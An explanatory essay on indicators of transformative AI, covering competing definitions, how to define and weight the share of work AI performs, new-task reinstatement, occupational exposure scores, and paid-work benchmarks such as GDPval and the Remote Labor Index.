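# Indicators for Judging Whether AI Has Become Transformative

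## What "transformative" means and what an indicator has to show

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some people think that such a change is under way or close, and others doubt that it will come at all. They disagree partly about the technology and partly about what evidence would show that AI had transformed the economy. Economists and forecasters have proposed measuring many things, including the share of work that AI does, wages, economic growth, electricity use, trips in driverless cars and the number of people who treat a chatbot as a companion. Such a quantity is an indicator if someone measures it repeatedly and uses it as evidence of how far AI has changed the economy or society. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which someone proposes to call AI transformative. An indicator can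 only be judged by how well it detects a particular change, and the main definitions of transformative AI differ on which change counts.

### The definitions

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has since become Coefficient Giving, adopted the term in 2016 to explain which kind of AI it cared about. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The first is the rough one: AI that sets off a change as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or bigger. Karnofsky conceded that this leaves a lot to judgment and added a second, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

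- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its total wages. (A task is a type of work within a job, such as reviewing a contract.)
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of such a transition.

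The condition about jobs and wages is far easier to check than the rest because it contains a number and a date. But it concerns what AI *could* do, so AI systems might satisfy it in a year when firms had barely begun to use them and wages and output had not moved. Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first.

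Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the size of the change it describes, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger on these measures than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

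*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, set a lower threshold by defining transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Dafoe placed this between the mundane reorganisation of industries and what he called revolutionary impacts, the scale that Karnofsky meant. He admitted that a wider concept might distract people from the largest effects, but he accepted that risk because large effects can start from things that look small, as the first steam engines did to most people who saw them.

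In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) reviewed four existing definitions, including these two, and found all of them ambiguous. It is unclear what counts as a radical change in welfare, or what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution. They looked for answers in economic history and identified three dimensions on which technological changes differ.

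Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat *practical irreversibility* as essential. A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would disrupt healthcare and trade so badly that a great many people would die. Nuclear weapons qualify because they permanently altered how great powers judge the consequences of war. *Breadth* is the number of aspects of life that the change reaches. Electricity altered nearly all of them, while nuclear technology altered a few. *Extremity* is the magnitude of the change relative to its period. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that electricity, despite its breadth, did not by itself shift the long-run measures of human progress in the way that the industrial revolution did.

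From these dimensions they build three levels.

| Level | Change the AI could bring about | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly within one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons in warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
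| Radically transformative AI | As broad, and extreme enough to change radically the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The analogues for the middle level are general-purpose technologies, the economists' term for technologies that start with much room for improvement and come to be widely used, with many applications and many knock-on effects in other industries. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use plain "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than Karnofsky does. His transformative AI corresponds to their top level. So one person can say that AI is already on its way to being transformative and another can deny it, even if they agree about the facts.

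They also leave open whether a society would pass through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not go on to transform everything else, and a sudden enough advance might have radical effects without smaller ones first. Watching for milder changes is therefore not a reliable way to anticipate the largest one.

The most recent of the main definitions, in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), adds speed. It defines transformative AI as a technology-driven change in the economy that is at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but happens in "a vastly shorter time". Its main example is an economy in which output no longer depends on the supply of human labour, because machines that improve and multiply can substitute for it. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda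 for economists, attribute the clause about speed to Karnofsky, but neither of his definitions contains it. Speed matters for measurement because the Industrial Revolution took about a century in Britain, and a change of that size might look unremarkable in any single year's growth figures if it took another century, but would stand out if it took ten or twenty years.

Karnofsky's condition on jobs and wages is the only part of these definitions that includes a figure. The definitions give no measure of how short "vastly shorter" is or how large "radical" is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that any one indicator has a sharp threshold, and prefer to read many together. Others have proposed specific thresholds, but they disagree about them.

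### The economic terms

Several of the proposed indicators come from national accounts. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and "real" GDP is that total adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises if workers become more skilled, but also if a firm buys a machine and gets the same output from fewer hours.

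Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to set the machines aside. It is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of more labour and more capital, where capital means buildings, equipment, software and the like. In the standard calculation,

$$g_{TFP} = g_Y - \alpha\, g_K - (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

where $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. Suppose that output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and that owners of capital receive 40% of income. Capital then accounts for 1.2 points of growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves TFP growth of 1.2%. Because TFP is a remainder, it picks up everything the other terms miss, from better management to errors in the data, and nothing in the number identifies the cause.

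The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. In the Stanford lab's example of an economy that no longer needs labour, the capital share would rise towards 100%.

### Capability, use and outcome

A long chain of events links the release of an AI system to a change in national income, and different indicators measure different stages of it. Capability indicators measure what AI can do, for instance by its score on a benchmark (a standard test) or the share of a set of paid tasks that it completes acceptably. Use indicators measure what people do with AI, for instance by the share of working hours in which they use an AI tool. Outcome indicators measure what changes as a result, including wages, employment, productivity and the labour share.

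Some of the confusion over the definitions comes from mixing up capability and outcomes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, so the term describes a capability, while transformative AI, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, is defined by its outcomes. Karnofsky's condition on jobs and wages uses a test of capability to judge whether AI is transformative, so it is only as reliable as the link between capability and outcomes.

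Capability tends to improve first, then use increases, and outcomes change last. This is partly because a firm can't make good use of a system that doesn't work yet, but the delays can be long even after it works. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the causes that believers in slow diffusion cite: regulatory approval, liability, the difficulty of reorganising a company, and missing infrastructure. It also describes the "productivity J-curve", the hypothesis that a general-purpose technology needs a long period of complementary investment before it shows up in aggregate figures. Firms spend money and hours retraining staff and redesigning work, but little of this counts as output, so measured productivity can stall or dip before it rises. Electricity, for example, took decades to produce measurable gains.

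The review cites a study of the Danish labour market by Humlum and Vestergaard that found minimal economy-wide effects through early 2024. That evidence is old and covers much weaker systems than those of 2026, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which follows twelve economic indicators, still saw "no decisive evidence of transformation" on 1 July 2026. We can conclude little from flat outcome figures, because they would appear both if AI had little economic effect and in the early part of a J-curve. A lag becomes a less convincing explanation as time passes, particularly for those who stress that people have adopted AI much faster than they adopted electricity, since faster adoption should probably shorten the wait for results too.

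Earlier indicators also have weaknesses. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) argues that capability measures can mislead about economic transformation because they don't capture how capabilities combine and scale inside organisations. A model may do well alone but badly as one of fifty copies that have to coordinate. The paper proposes measuring how output grows with the number of identical copies, with computing power per copy held fixed, and tracking what firms spend on AI relative to their human payroll. Indicators of use can mislead because a business may sign up for AI without integrating it deeply, and because people's reports of how much AI helps them may not match its measured effect.

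Two other kinds of indicator can change even before AI capability does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would track inputs, such as computing power, energy and the pay of AI researchers, and also share prices and interest rates. But these indicators reflect how hard companies are trying and what investors expect, and either group can be wrong.

### What a good indicator needs

An appendix to Dafoe's agenda sets out what makes a good target for forecasts, and most of it applies to indicators as well. He puts the central requirement in terms of probability. Let $E$ be the important event and $Y$ the indicator's reaching its target. A good indicator has

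$$P(Y \mid E) \approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{not } Y \mid \text{not } E) \approx 1$$

so that it nearly always fires when the event is happening or close, and nearly always stays quiet otherwise. It is easy to neglect the requirement of staying quiet. Take an indicator that fires in 90% of cases where a transformation is under way and in 10% of cases where none is, and an observer who starts out thinking a transformation 5% likely. After the indicator fires, the observer should think it about 32% likely. That is a big update, but the odds are still two to one that the alarm is false.

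An indicator also has to move in a predictable direction. The economist William Nordhaus proposed watching for a rising ratio of capital to output, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped the idea because transformation could move the ratio either way. Capital might build up early in a wave of automation, before output responds, and raise the ratio. Later, each unit of capital would probably produce more, and the ratio would fall.

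A change in an indicator must also be attributable to AI, which is hardest to establish for outcome indicators. Employment can fall because a central bank has raised interest rates. GDP can rise because companies are building data centres, which is an effect of AI in one sense, but it would happen even if the systems inside never did any useful work. Attribution is easier for use indicators, since they at least record people using AI systems. Timeliness conflicts with relevance because, as explained above, the figures closest to what people mean by transformation are the last to arrive.

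Dafoe worries that people may game a target by finding ways to hit it without the important event being near. He also notes that a target can become a symbol, and researchers may then concentrate on it for its own sake. Benchmarks are clearly vulnerable to this, while national TFP seems harder to game.

The value of an indicator also depends on its baseline, meaning the level or trend one would expect without AI. If the labour share was already falling before the technology arrived, its fall alone is weak evidence. The Stanford lab fits a statistical model to each of its series on data up to 2019, then checks whether recent values are unusual by that standard. A set of indicators should also not count the same fact twice. If the capital share rises by a point because the labour share has dropped by a point, the two changes are one piece of evidence.

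Dafoe also asks that a target be well specified, so that nobody argues afterwards about what the question meant. The most systematic attempt to do this is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers), along with 60 "superforecasters", who have records of unusual accuracy, and 1,400 members of the American public. About once a month they answer five or six questions on topics such as AI's abilities, adoption and effects. Written criteria state in advance how each question will be settled, and the organisers tie rewards to scoring rules under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

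Even a careful forecasting question can rely on an uncertain baseline. The median expert on the panel forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. When they answered, respondents saw a historical value of 2%, taken from an early version of a working paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The forecast is therefore nine times the figure the experts saw, but a little over four times the corrected one.

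## How to define the share of work performed by AI

The LEAP forecast of 18% refers to work hours in which generative AI assists a person. Someone who asks what share of jobs AI has automated wants a different number, and two people who agree on every fact about how firms use AI can give answers as far apart as 0% and 100%. The share of work performed by AI is the fraction of a stated body of work that AI does. It becomes a definite number only after an analyst has made five choices:

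- the unit, which can be jobs, tasks or hours
- the weights, which can reflect the number of workers, the time they spend or the wages they earn
- the base year, meaning the year whose work makes up the total
- whether to count what AI could do or only what people actually use it for
- whether to count augmentation, where AI helps a person who still does the task, or only automation, where AI does the task in the person's place

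### A hundred jobs with ten tasks each

In an economy of 100 jobs, each consisting of ten tasks that take equal time, AI might take over three tasks in every job. The share of tasks automated would then be 30%, but the share of jobs fully automated would be zero. An analyst who counts a job as automated once AI does a quarter of its tasks would report 100% of jobs as automated.

Published estimates disagree for the same reason. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), a paper on how work might be divided between people, AI agents and robots, contrasts Frey and Osborne's study of which occupations computers could take over with later work by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn. It notes that estimates built up from tasks often imply a lower risk of automation. If an analyst rates an occupation as a whole, everyone in it gets the same rating, including people who spend most of their day on things a machine can't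 do. But task-based estimates aren't always lower. In the example, the task-based figure of 30% lies between the figures from the two ways of counting jobs.

Measuring the share in hours changes the answer again if the tasks differ in length. If the three tasks used to take four hours of a forty-hour week, AI does 10% of the work by this measure. The hours have to be those a person used to spend, or would need, because nobody spends time on a task once AI does all of it.

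Weighting by wages makes no difference if AI does three of the ten tasks in every job and each task earns an equal part of the job's pay, since 30% of every wage is 30% of the total wage bill. It matters when AI's work is spread unevenly across jobs. If AI does all ten tasks in 30 of the jobs and none in the other 70, it still does 300 tasks, and the share by headcount is still 30%. But if those 30 jobs pay twice as much as the rest, AI has taken over work that earned 46% of all wages. If they pay half as much, the figure is 18%. At two and a half times the pay, it is 52%, which would meet Karnofsky's condition that AI be able to do the work behind more than half of total wages, even though AI does nothing in 70% of the jobs.

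The gap between the tasks AI could do and those it actually does depends partly on cost. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a firm that gives a task to AI only if that makes an acceptable result cheaper, counting the cost of failed attempts and of human review and correction. AI might therefore be able to do three tasks in every job but do none of them, because computing power is too expensive or the output needs too much checking. Levy Yeyati (2026) makes the same distinction in *Burning the Bridge*, a model of economies that import AI services, but assumes that AI agents are always cheaper than people, so firms give them every task they can do. This simplification is reasonable for studying trade, but an indicator based on it would count tasks AI could do as tasks it already does.

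Review time also blurs the line between automation and augmentation. In Esposito and Zhang's model, if AI does a fraction $a$ of the tasks and each of these still needs a fraction $v$ of the original human time for checking, the human time needed per unit of output is

$$\ell = 1 - (1-v)\,a$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $v = 0.2$, people work 24% fewer hours per unit of output even though AI does 30% of the tasks. As $v$ rises, the person moves from glancing at finished work toward doing the work with AI's help. An analyst can count assisted work in full, in part, or not at all, and none of these choices is obviously wrong.

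### Affected tasks, diffusion and automation

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is linked to the AI developer Anthropic, settle all five choices in a short formula. Their unit is the task instance, a single performance of a task, such as one contract review. This matters because AI usually arrives instance by instance, with a firm using it for some contracts and not for others. They weight each task by its share of all payments to labour in 2024, which they treat as the last year before large language models spread. The formula uses three quantities:

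- $m$, the affected mass, is the share of all labour tasks, by those weights, that AI affects.
- $d$, the diffusion share, is the fraction of the instances of those tasks that people or firms actually perform with AI.
- $\psi$, the automation share, is the fraction of the AI-performed instances that AI does outright.

The share of work performed with AI, and the part of it that AI automates, are then

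$$\text{share performed with AI} = m \times d, \qquad \text{share automated} = m \times d \times \psi$$

The multiplication only works if $d$ is an average weighted by the importance of each task. Suppose AI affects two tasks. One accounts for 10% of labour payments, and AI handles 80% of its instances. The other accounts for 20%, and AI handles 20% of its instances. AI then performs 8% plus 4%, or 12%, of all labour tasks. The two tasks together account for 30% of labour payments and the weighted average is 40%, so the multiplication also gives 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%. An unweighted average would be 50%, which would give 15%.

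For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues set $m$ at 0.14 and $d$ at 0.10, so AI performs 1.4% of labour task instances. Reporting the share that AI affects would instead give 14%, a figure ten times as large.

Neither input directly measures the quantity in the formula. The 0.14 is an observed-exposure figure, which comes from records of work-related use of Anthropic's Claude models and gives assistive use half weight. The formula is supposed to count assisted instances in full and separate them out later with $\psi$. If automated and assistive use were equally common, full counting would raise $m$ to about 0.19 and the share to 1.9%. The value of $d$ is a judgment. Surveys show how many firms use AI, and Korinek and colleagues reduced those figures because a firm that has adopted AI uses it for only a few tasks and for only some instances of each. If they had set $d$ to 0.05 or 0.20, the share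 would be 0.7% or 2.8%. All of these shares are small, but determining whether the share had doubled in a year would require better inputs.

They then assume values for the start of 2030 in three scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass, $m$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion, $d$ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Share of labour tasks performed with AI, $m \times d$ | 4% | 12% | 30% |
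| Automation share, $\psi$ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Share of labour tasks automated, $m \times d \times \psi$ | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| AI's share of cognitive work, $m \times d / 0.624$ | 6% | 19% | 48% |

The last row uses a different total. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which make up 62.4% of American employment. All of AI's work falls within that 62.4%, so 30% of labour tasks is about 48% of cognitive work. Both "AI does 30% of the work" and "AI does almost half of the work" can describe the extreme scenario. If the total also includes the work that machines and other capital already did in 2024, AI's share falls to 18%, because labour received 60% of income.

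Dividing by 0.624 also mixes two weightings, because the formula weights tasks by pay, while 62.4% is cognitive occupations' share of jobs. The two weightings are equivalent in the model because everyone starts on the same wage. But managers and professionals tend to earn more than cleaners and farm labourers, so cognitive occupations probably receive more than 62.4% of wages. If they received 70%, AI's share of cognitive work in the extreme scenario would be 43%.

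Because the model excludes robotics, $m$ can never exceed 0.624. A threshold such as 80% of all work could therefore never be reached in the model, however good AI became at office work. The mid-2026 value of $m$ comes from recorded use, but Korinek and colleagues chose the 2030 values from the range of expert ratings of what AI could feasibly do. Anyone who checks the scenarios in 2030 will have to choose between recorded use and expert ratings.

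The same value of $m \times d$ can describe different situations. A share of 12% could mean that AI affects 30% of tasks and handles 40% of the instances of those tasks, or that it affects 60% and handles 20%. In the second case, most of the remaining growth could come from adoption, without any improvement in the technology.

The value of $\psi$ matters just as much for anyone interested in workers. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected by 2030 and converted the answers into the same quantities. The medians were 0.44 for $m$, 0.40 for $d$ and 0.47 for $\psi$. Multiplying them implies that AI would perform about 18% of labour tasks and automate about 8%, though this is only a rough guide because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. The public therefore seems to expect much more AI work than in the substantial scenario,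 but slightly less automation.

Whether to count augmentation therefore depends on what the number is for. In the model, the productivity gain depends on $m \times d$ and on how much AI saves per instance, regardless of who or what does the work. The split of income between workers and owners of capital also depends on $\psi$, because the entire wage bill for an automated instance moves to capital.

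### Work that did not exist before

Roughly four in ten American workers worked on farms in 1900, compared with fewer than two in a hundred today. Machines were only one of the causes, but measured against the jobs of 1900, the change in farming alone removed more than a third of all work. An analyst who started from a list of today's jobs would miss almost all of this change, because the list covers only what people are still paid to do and so leaves out nearly everything that machines took over long ago.

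A variation on the toy economy shows how much results from the two baselines can differ. Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, all done by people. Each year AI takes over five of them, oldest first, and five new tasks appear that only people can do. AI has automated 50% of the original tasks after ten years and 100% after twenty, but people still do 100 tasks. An analyst who lists people's tasks each January and counts how many AI has taken over by December will report 5% every year. If the total is everything that people and AI do, AI's share after twenty years is 50%.

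In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the loss of people's tasks to machines the displacement effect, and the creation of new tasks for people the reinstatement effect. They estimate both indirectly from industry-level data. They attribute slower employment growth over the preceding three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues read these estimates as showing that the creation of new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then fell to about half the rate of automation until 2017.

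Korinek and colleagues build this into their scenarios as a reinstatement ratio, $\rho$, the amount of new labour tasks created per unit of tasks automated. The amount of work left for people then changes by

$$-(1-\rho)\,\psi\, m\, d$$

The modest scenario sets $\rho$ to its recent historical value of 0.5, so AI automates 2% of labour tasks but the total available to people shrinks by only 1%. In the substantial scenario, $\rho$ is 0.25 and the loss is just under 7%. The extreme scenario has no new tasks, so the loss is the full 27%.

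Most economic research on technology and employment has treated the set of tasks as fixed. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) challenges that assumption with eight decades of data on job titles. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words. When census staff repeatedly see a description that fits no existing title, they can add a new one to an internal index of around 30,000 occupational titles. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded new titles that only reworded old ones. They estimate that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

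The 60% figure is approximate because the census does not record how many people hold each detailed title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if a third of the titles within an occupation are new, a third of its workers hold them. In 1940, the one year for which they could check this against individual responses, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but less than proportionally, so the method may overstate new work somewhat. New titles also appear late because a job has to become common before it enters the index; "sommelier" was added in 2010. The Census Bureau doesn't systematically delete obsolete titles, so the index can't show how much of the work of 1940 has disappeared.

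Shorter periods are even harder to measure. Esposito and Zhang, using the same data, report that titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s for 11.4% in 2000. In an earlier study that used a different catalogue of titles, Lin found that the share of new work fell over the same period, from 8.2% to 4.4%. Economists can be fairly confident that new work matters over a lifetime, but much less confident about whether it is speeding up or slowing down.

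Even so, these numbers give some idea of whether new work could keep up with AI. At 4% to 11% of employment per decade, new titles would account for about 1.5% to 4% in the three and a half years between mid-2026 and 2030. That is about enough to offset the 2% of tasks that AI automates in the modest scenario, but far short of the 27% in the extreme one. The comparison is crude because job titles and tasks are different units, but new work would evidently have to arrive several times faster than usual to keep up in the extreme scenario.

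There is also reason to doubt that automation creates new work to replace the work it displaces. Autor and colleagues used the text of American patents to separate innovations that resemble workers' tasks (automation) from those that resemble what an occupation produces (augmentation). New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation, but automation did not predict them. If this holds for AI, $\rho$ should be lower when $\psi$ is high, so we cannot assume that $\rho$ will stay at its twentieth-century value. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios do pair a lower $\rho$ with a higher $\psi$, but they present both as assumptions.

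### The case for each baseline

A fixed basket of work, such as the work done in 2024, makes measurements from different years comparable. It also makes a forecast easier to settle, because new occupations cannot change the total while the forecast is open. Karnofsky's condition uses a fixed basket, the tasks that made up most jobs in 2016. Because people seldom take work back from machines, the automated share of the basket tends to keep rising, and a takeover like that of farm work still counts after it is complete.

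The same property is its main weakness. Over a long enough period, ordinary technical progress will push the share past almost any threshold, and in the toy economy it reaches 100% while everyone still has plenty of work. The old weights also become less relevant as the economy changes, and work that nobody did in the base year doesn't count at all, even if AI does it. If a company had AI summarise every telephone call it receives, something it never paid a person to do, AI's share of the 2024 basket would not change. Autor and colleagues face a similar gap, since new job titles only show new work done by people.

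Looking only at the basket's losses can also give a badly distorted picture of employment. Esposito and Zhang's history of the computing era contains a good example, with firms in place of tasks. Between 1978 and 1998, American firms that already existed at the start lost 5.7 million jobs. Firms that entered during the period had 45.7 million employees by its end, 42% of the total. A statistician who followed only the original firms would have reported a decline in a period when employment rose by 37 million. (Many of the new firms did familiar kinds of work, so these are not all new tasks.)

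The case for using today's jobs as the baseline is that they show what the economy still needs people for, which matters most to someone choosing a career or worrying about wages. This baseline correctly counts the farm workers' descendants who became nurses and software developers as doing work that machines can't yet do. An analyst can also measure AI's share of the work with current surveys, without estimating how long a vanished task would have taken.

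But a share measured against a current baseline can stay low throughout a transformation as large as the one in farming. It may even fall because AI has become more capable. The LEAP question about assisted work hours, for example, uses the hours people are working at the time as its baseline. If AI goes from helping with a task to doing all of it, the assisted hours disappear from the count.

New work also appears in the statistics later than lost work does. In an example from Esposito and Zhang, an established software company that uses AI to answer support requests already has the customers and the queue, so it can cut human hours quickly. An entrepreneur who uses AI to write a new product still has to find customers and make the product reliable before hiring anyone, and the entrepreneur's own unpaid work doesn't appear in payroll data. Esposito and Zhang propose tracking a net reinstatement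 ratio and show that statistics can overstate displacement for years if they record new work late. Korinek and colleagues instead assume that workers take up new tasks as soon as the tasks appear, so an early estimate of $\rho$ from payroll data would probably be lower than the ratio in their model.

The fixed basket of work seems the better starting point for judging whether AI has become transformative, provided that the threshold has a deadline. Farm work took most of a century to shrink to its present size, and an equal fall within ten years would have been a different kind of event. Similarly, automating half of the work of 2024 by 2035 would count as transformative, but taking until 2100 might be no more than the usual rate of change.

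## Tests of how much paid work AI systems can do

One way to estimate how much of a body of work AI can do is to read descriptions of the tasks and judge whether AI could do them or speed them up. This takes little enough effort to cover every occupation, but the judges may be wrong. Another way is to give AI systems actual pieces of work and grade the results, which produces better evidence about a much smaller sample.

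### Exposure scores

An occupation's exposure, unlike its observed exposure, is a rating of how much of its work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced ratings that several later estimates rely on. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which listed 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. For each task, a rater decided whether a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality, and chose one of three labels:

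- E0: it could not.
- E1: it could, through a chat interface such as ChatGPT.
- E2: it could not by itself, but it could with extra software that someone might build around it.

One set of labels came from people, namely the authors and some contractors who had experience of reviewing the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied another. Eloundou and colleagues then calculated three scores for each occupation:

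$$\alpha = E_1, \qquad \beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2, \qquad \zeta = E_1 + E_2$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the shares of the occupation's tasks labelled E1 and E2, and tasks that O*NET marks as core count twice as much as supplemental ones. Suppose an occupation has two core tasks, one labelled E1 and the other E2, and two supplemental tasks, one labelled E2 and the other E0. Each core task has a weight of a third and each supplemental task a sixth, so $\alpha$ is 33%, $\beta$ is 58% and $\zeta$ is 83%.

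The choice of score matters just as much across the economy. About 3% of American workers have at least half of their tasks exposed under $\alpha$, 19% under $\beta$ and 49% under $\zeta$. Even an occupation that scored 100% might need all its human workers, because a task counts as exposed if AI halves the time it takes, and a person may have to do the remaining work.

The human raters mostly lacked experience of the occupations and often didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. O*NET lists "execute sales or other financial transactions" under both online merchants and casino cashiers, but only the merchants can do it entirely on a computer. People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of the labels for direct exposure (E1). However, both gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time.

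Counting the jobs exposed to AI requires a cut-off. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a later scale from the same research. The scale sorts tasks by how much of each one AI could complete at high quality: none (T0), up to half (T1), 50–90% (T2), 90–99% (T3) or all of it (T4). The number of American jobs counted as exposed varies widely with the cut-off chosen.

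| Share of a job's work that AI must be able to do | Jobs that qualify |
|---|---|
| All of it | About 1% |
| At least 90% | More than a quarter |
| At least half | About 42% |
| Any of it | About 71% |

Over a quarter of American employment falls between the first two rows. Whether those jobs are safe depends on the last few percent of the work. If a person has to be present to do it, each job might survive in a different form. But if a firm can separate it from the rest, the work left over from twenty jobs that are 95% automatable would be enough for only one worker. The distribution doesn't show which of these will happen.

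Cut-offs also affect estimates weighted by pay. Arnon estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed, while the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates about 20% from the same ratings. The original scale gives T2 tasks a score of 0.5 for convenience. Acemoglu took this to mean that AI could do half of such a task, and he excluded T2 tasks because he counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half. Arnon instead used the scale's definition of 50–90% and counted these tasks at 70%. He also weighted T3 tasks at 95%, where Acemoglu had used 75%. Adding T1 tasks at 25% would raise Arnon's figure to 48%.

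### Grading finished work

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI's work with that of experienced professionals. It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. The 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses and software developers, are the mainly digital ones with the highest total earnings in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request, any necessary files and a finished product. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

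For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's product with the professional's without being told which was which. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which they judged the AI's product to be better or equally good. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first round, at 47.6%. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

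The score measures how often AI matched a particular professional, not how often its work was usable. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losing products bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. The score also depends partly on taste, since human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

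The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, produced very different results in the same month. It uses 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers on the platform Upwork. They include product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements and data visualisations. On average, a project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

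Three evaluators examine each AI product and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The best agent in the first round, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%. Its share was lower when weighted by price, as the projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%. Many failures were crude, with almost 18% of the AI products containing corrupted files and one agent delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

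The score has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase probably comes from better testing conditions. According to Brand and Burnham's (2026) review from the research institute Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, the original evaluations had a one-hour time limit and little relevant software. The newer agents have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. But the newer conditions are closer to how a business would use the models, so the early scores were arguably too low.

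### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting, while a version of the same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so improvement over time can't explain the gap between the tests. The grading method doesn't seem to explain much of it either, since in both tests people compare the AI's work with a professional's.

The main difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, usually producing a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The Remote Labor Index is weighted heavily towards visual and audio work, partly because its organisers chose projects that evaluators could inspect in a web browser. These projects require agents to operate design software and notice when something looks or sounds wrong, which has been much harder for models than producing text.

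Brand and Burnham also pointed to the length of the freelance projects, but longer projects were no less likely to succeed when the Center for AI Safety grouped its newer results by how long each project had taken a person. Agents still failed at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, yet finished some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. On GDPval, however, scores do fall as tasks get longer.

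The tests sample different parts of the economy, and nobody has weighted their results to represent all of it, so neither percentage is the share of paid work that AI can do. A score of 74% doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of the work in 44 occupations, and 15.8% is not an estimate for all remote work.

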